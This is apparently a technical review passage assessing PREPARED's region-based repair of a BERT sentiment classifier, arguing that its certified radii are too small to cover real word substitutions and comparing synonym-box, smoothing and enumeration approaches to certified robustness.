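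The share of sentences that DeepT could handle is also uncertain. Shi and colleagues give 872 sentences for SST's validation set, of which 66 would be 7.6% and 26 would be 3.0%. But Tao and Thakur used the default validation set in DeepT's training scripts, whose size they do not give. The accuracy figures suggest that the scripts keep only a tenth of the test set. If they also keep only a tenth of the validation set, the shares would be about 76% and 30%.

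A fivefold increase in the radius reduced the number of usable sentences from 66 to 26. The 100% success rate excludes the sentences that dropped out, so it does not reflect cases in which no guarantee was possible.

The usable sentences may also have been easier than average. A sentence can be certified only if the network labels it correctly, so the original network classified at least 60 of the 66 (91%) correctly, compared with 84% on the test set. With so few sentences, chance could explain that difference.

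### What a radius of 0.0001 means in words

BERT represents each token by a vector from a fixed list. Replacing a word changes the input from one of these vectors to another, and no text corresponds to the points in between. A certified region is therefore useful against changes in wording only if it is large enough to contain the vectors of other words.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) measures the distance between word vectors as the largest difference in any entry, as in the BERT experiment. It compares words with their synonyms, their antonyms and misspellings that drop one character. A radius of 0.0001 was well below the average distance between a word and its misspelling, a level the paper calls "sub-typo". The measurements come from a toy model with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, so they do not transfer directly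 to BERT.

Shi and colleagues' results also suggest that the radii in the BERT experiment are too small to reach a synonym. For their one-layer Yelp classifier, the nearest replacement word that changed the label was at an average distance of 0.155 by this measure, and never closer than 0.117. Even that minimum is about 230 times the larger BERT radius, 0.0005, and about 1,170 times the smaller one. Synonyms can be closer than words that change the label, and another model's vectors can have a different scale, but together these differences would have to be very large to bring a synonym within 0.0005.

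*NLP Verification* (2024) reports a related problem for methods that represent a whole sentence by one vector. Some verification algorithms save time by working with regions smaller than the set of interest, but for text those regions are so small that they contain almost no sentences.

Rounding a number near 0.1 to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can change it by up to 0.00024. A guarantee at 0.0001 would not cover an error that large, but one at 0.0005 would.

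Each of PREPARED's certified boxes therefore probably contains only one text, the original sentence. If so, the region guarantee covers no more wordings than point repair does, though it adds a small safety margin.

The certified radius is only a lower limit on the true one, so a small radius doesn't prove that the repaired network is fragile. WARP's radii for BERT, for example, were hundreds of times smaller than the distances at which random changes first altered the label. La Malfa, Wu and Laurenti (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, measure the gap by comparing a lower limit from linear bounds with an upper limit from a search for word substitutions that change the label. Tao and Thakur report no upper limits for their repaired BERT network, so nobody can tell how much of the small radius comes from DeepT and how much from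 the network.

### Guarantees for word substitutions

Other researchers define the requirement in terms of words from the start. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on certified robustness for text classifiers, gives each word a set of synonyms, its nearest neighbours within a chosen distance in the embedding space. The classifier must keep its label when any number of words in the text are replaced with their synonyms.

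PREPARED could in principle enforce such a requirement. For each word, a user could take the smallest box that contains the vectors of all its synonyms and pass these boxes to DeepT. Bonaert and colleagues used DeepT to certify robustness to synonym attacks, so it can handle regions that cover a word's synonyms for some networks. Tao and Thakur did not try this in a repair.

*SAFER* (2020) instead uses randomized smoothing to obtain guarantees about words. Its classifier makes many random copies of a text, replacing each word with one from a set of similar words, and chooses the label that the network gives most often. Suppose an attacker replaces two words, and each new word shares 90% of its set with the word it replaced. The random copies of the two texts can then be matched so that at least $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of them are identical, so no label's share can change by more than 19 percentage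 points. A label given to 70% of the copies of the original text is therefore given to at least 51% of the copies of the altered text, and the decision cannot change.

This argument uses only the network's outputs, so it applies to networks of any size, including those with softmax, layer normalization and GELU. In the survey by Li and colleagues, smoothing methods scale to ImageNet, while methods based on linear bounds scale only to the smaller TinyImageNet.

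Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) used another form of smoothing to certify more than half of the texts in SST-2 against any change of two words, and more than half of the news articles in AG News against any change of five. These guarantees cover real changes in wording, on the same kind of sentences as in the BERT experiment.

Smoothing is not a substitute for repair, however, because it cannot correct a label that the vote gets wrong. Its guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network itself, and has a small probability of error because the vote relies on random samples. The vote also requires many runs for each text.

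When only a few words change, a simpler method avoids bounds by running the network on each variant with that few changes and using the exact linear program for the last layer. A ten-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has about 60 million variants, but only 1,176, including the original, differ in at most two words. For 66 such sentences, this gives about 78,000 inequalities, close to the 80,000 that PRoViT needed for 2,000 images. The program might have no solution, because the last layer of a two-label classifier has few useful unknowns. If there is a solution, the guarantee covers actual synonyms, which PREPARED's boxes probably do not.

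Neither synonym boxes nor lists of substitutions cover inserted or deleted words. In 2024, *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* identified only one verifier for arbitrary combinations of such changes, ARC, which works on recurrent networks but not on transformers.

### Small losses on small regions

In the published results, when PREPARED found a repair, the edited model lost at most 1.7 points of accuracy on BERT and 4.0 on the image classifiers. PREPARED also did better than every baseline that met the full requirement. Its bounds are loose, but the last layer evidently had enough freedom to satisfy them without serious damage.

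These results do not show that region repair is already useful for language, because the regions in the BERT experiment are probably too small to contain a single change of wording. Larger regions would widen DeepT's ranges, and the repair would have to compensate with larger edits or fail. The loss of accuracy rose from 0.55 points at the smaller radius to 1.65 at the larger one, even though the larger radius was used with fewer than half as many sentences. These are only two data points, from different sets of sentences, but the increase is what one would expect.

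Better verifiers would help, but progress on deep transformers is slow. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in September 2026, tests its multi-layer certificates on a synthetic four-layer transformer with 32-dimensional inputs. Propagating its bounds layer by layer failed in every multi-layer test. Approximating the earlier layers with a single linear function worked, but this method estimates the approximation error from 30 sampled points, which may not include the worst case.

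Certified training may help more than better verifiers would. Li and colleagues observe that networks usually achieve high certified robustness after such training. The image classifiers that PREPARED repaired came from earlier work on SABR, so they had already undergone certified training. A transformer trained the same way might allow repairs over larger regions, though it would probably be less accurate before the repair.

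Tao and Thakur do not report several measurements that would settle how conservative PREPARED is. These are how much the weights changed, how much smaller the change could have been with exact bounds, the largest radius at which each sentence still had a repair, and the distances between synonyms in the BERT model they repaired. Others cannot easily make these measurements, because intellectual property restrictions kept Tao and Thakur from releasing the code. The most informative next experiment would be to repair the same BERT classifier over synonym boxes and report how many sentences have a repair and how much accuracy drops.
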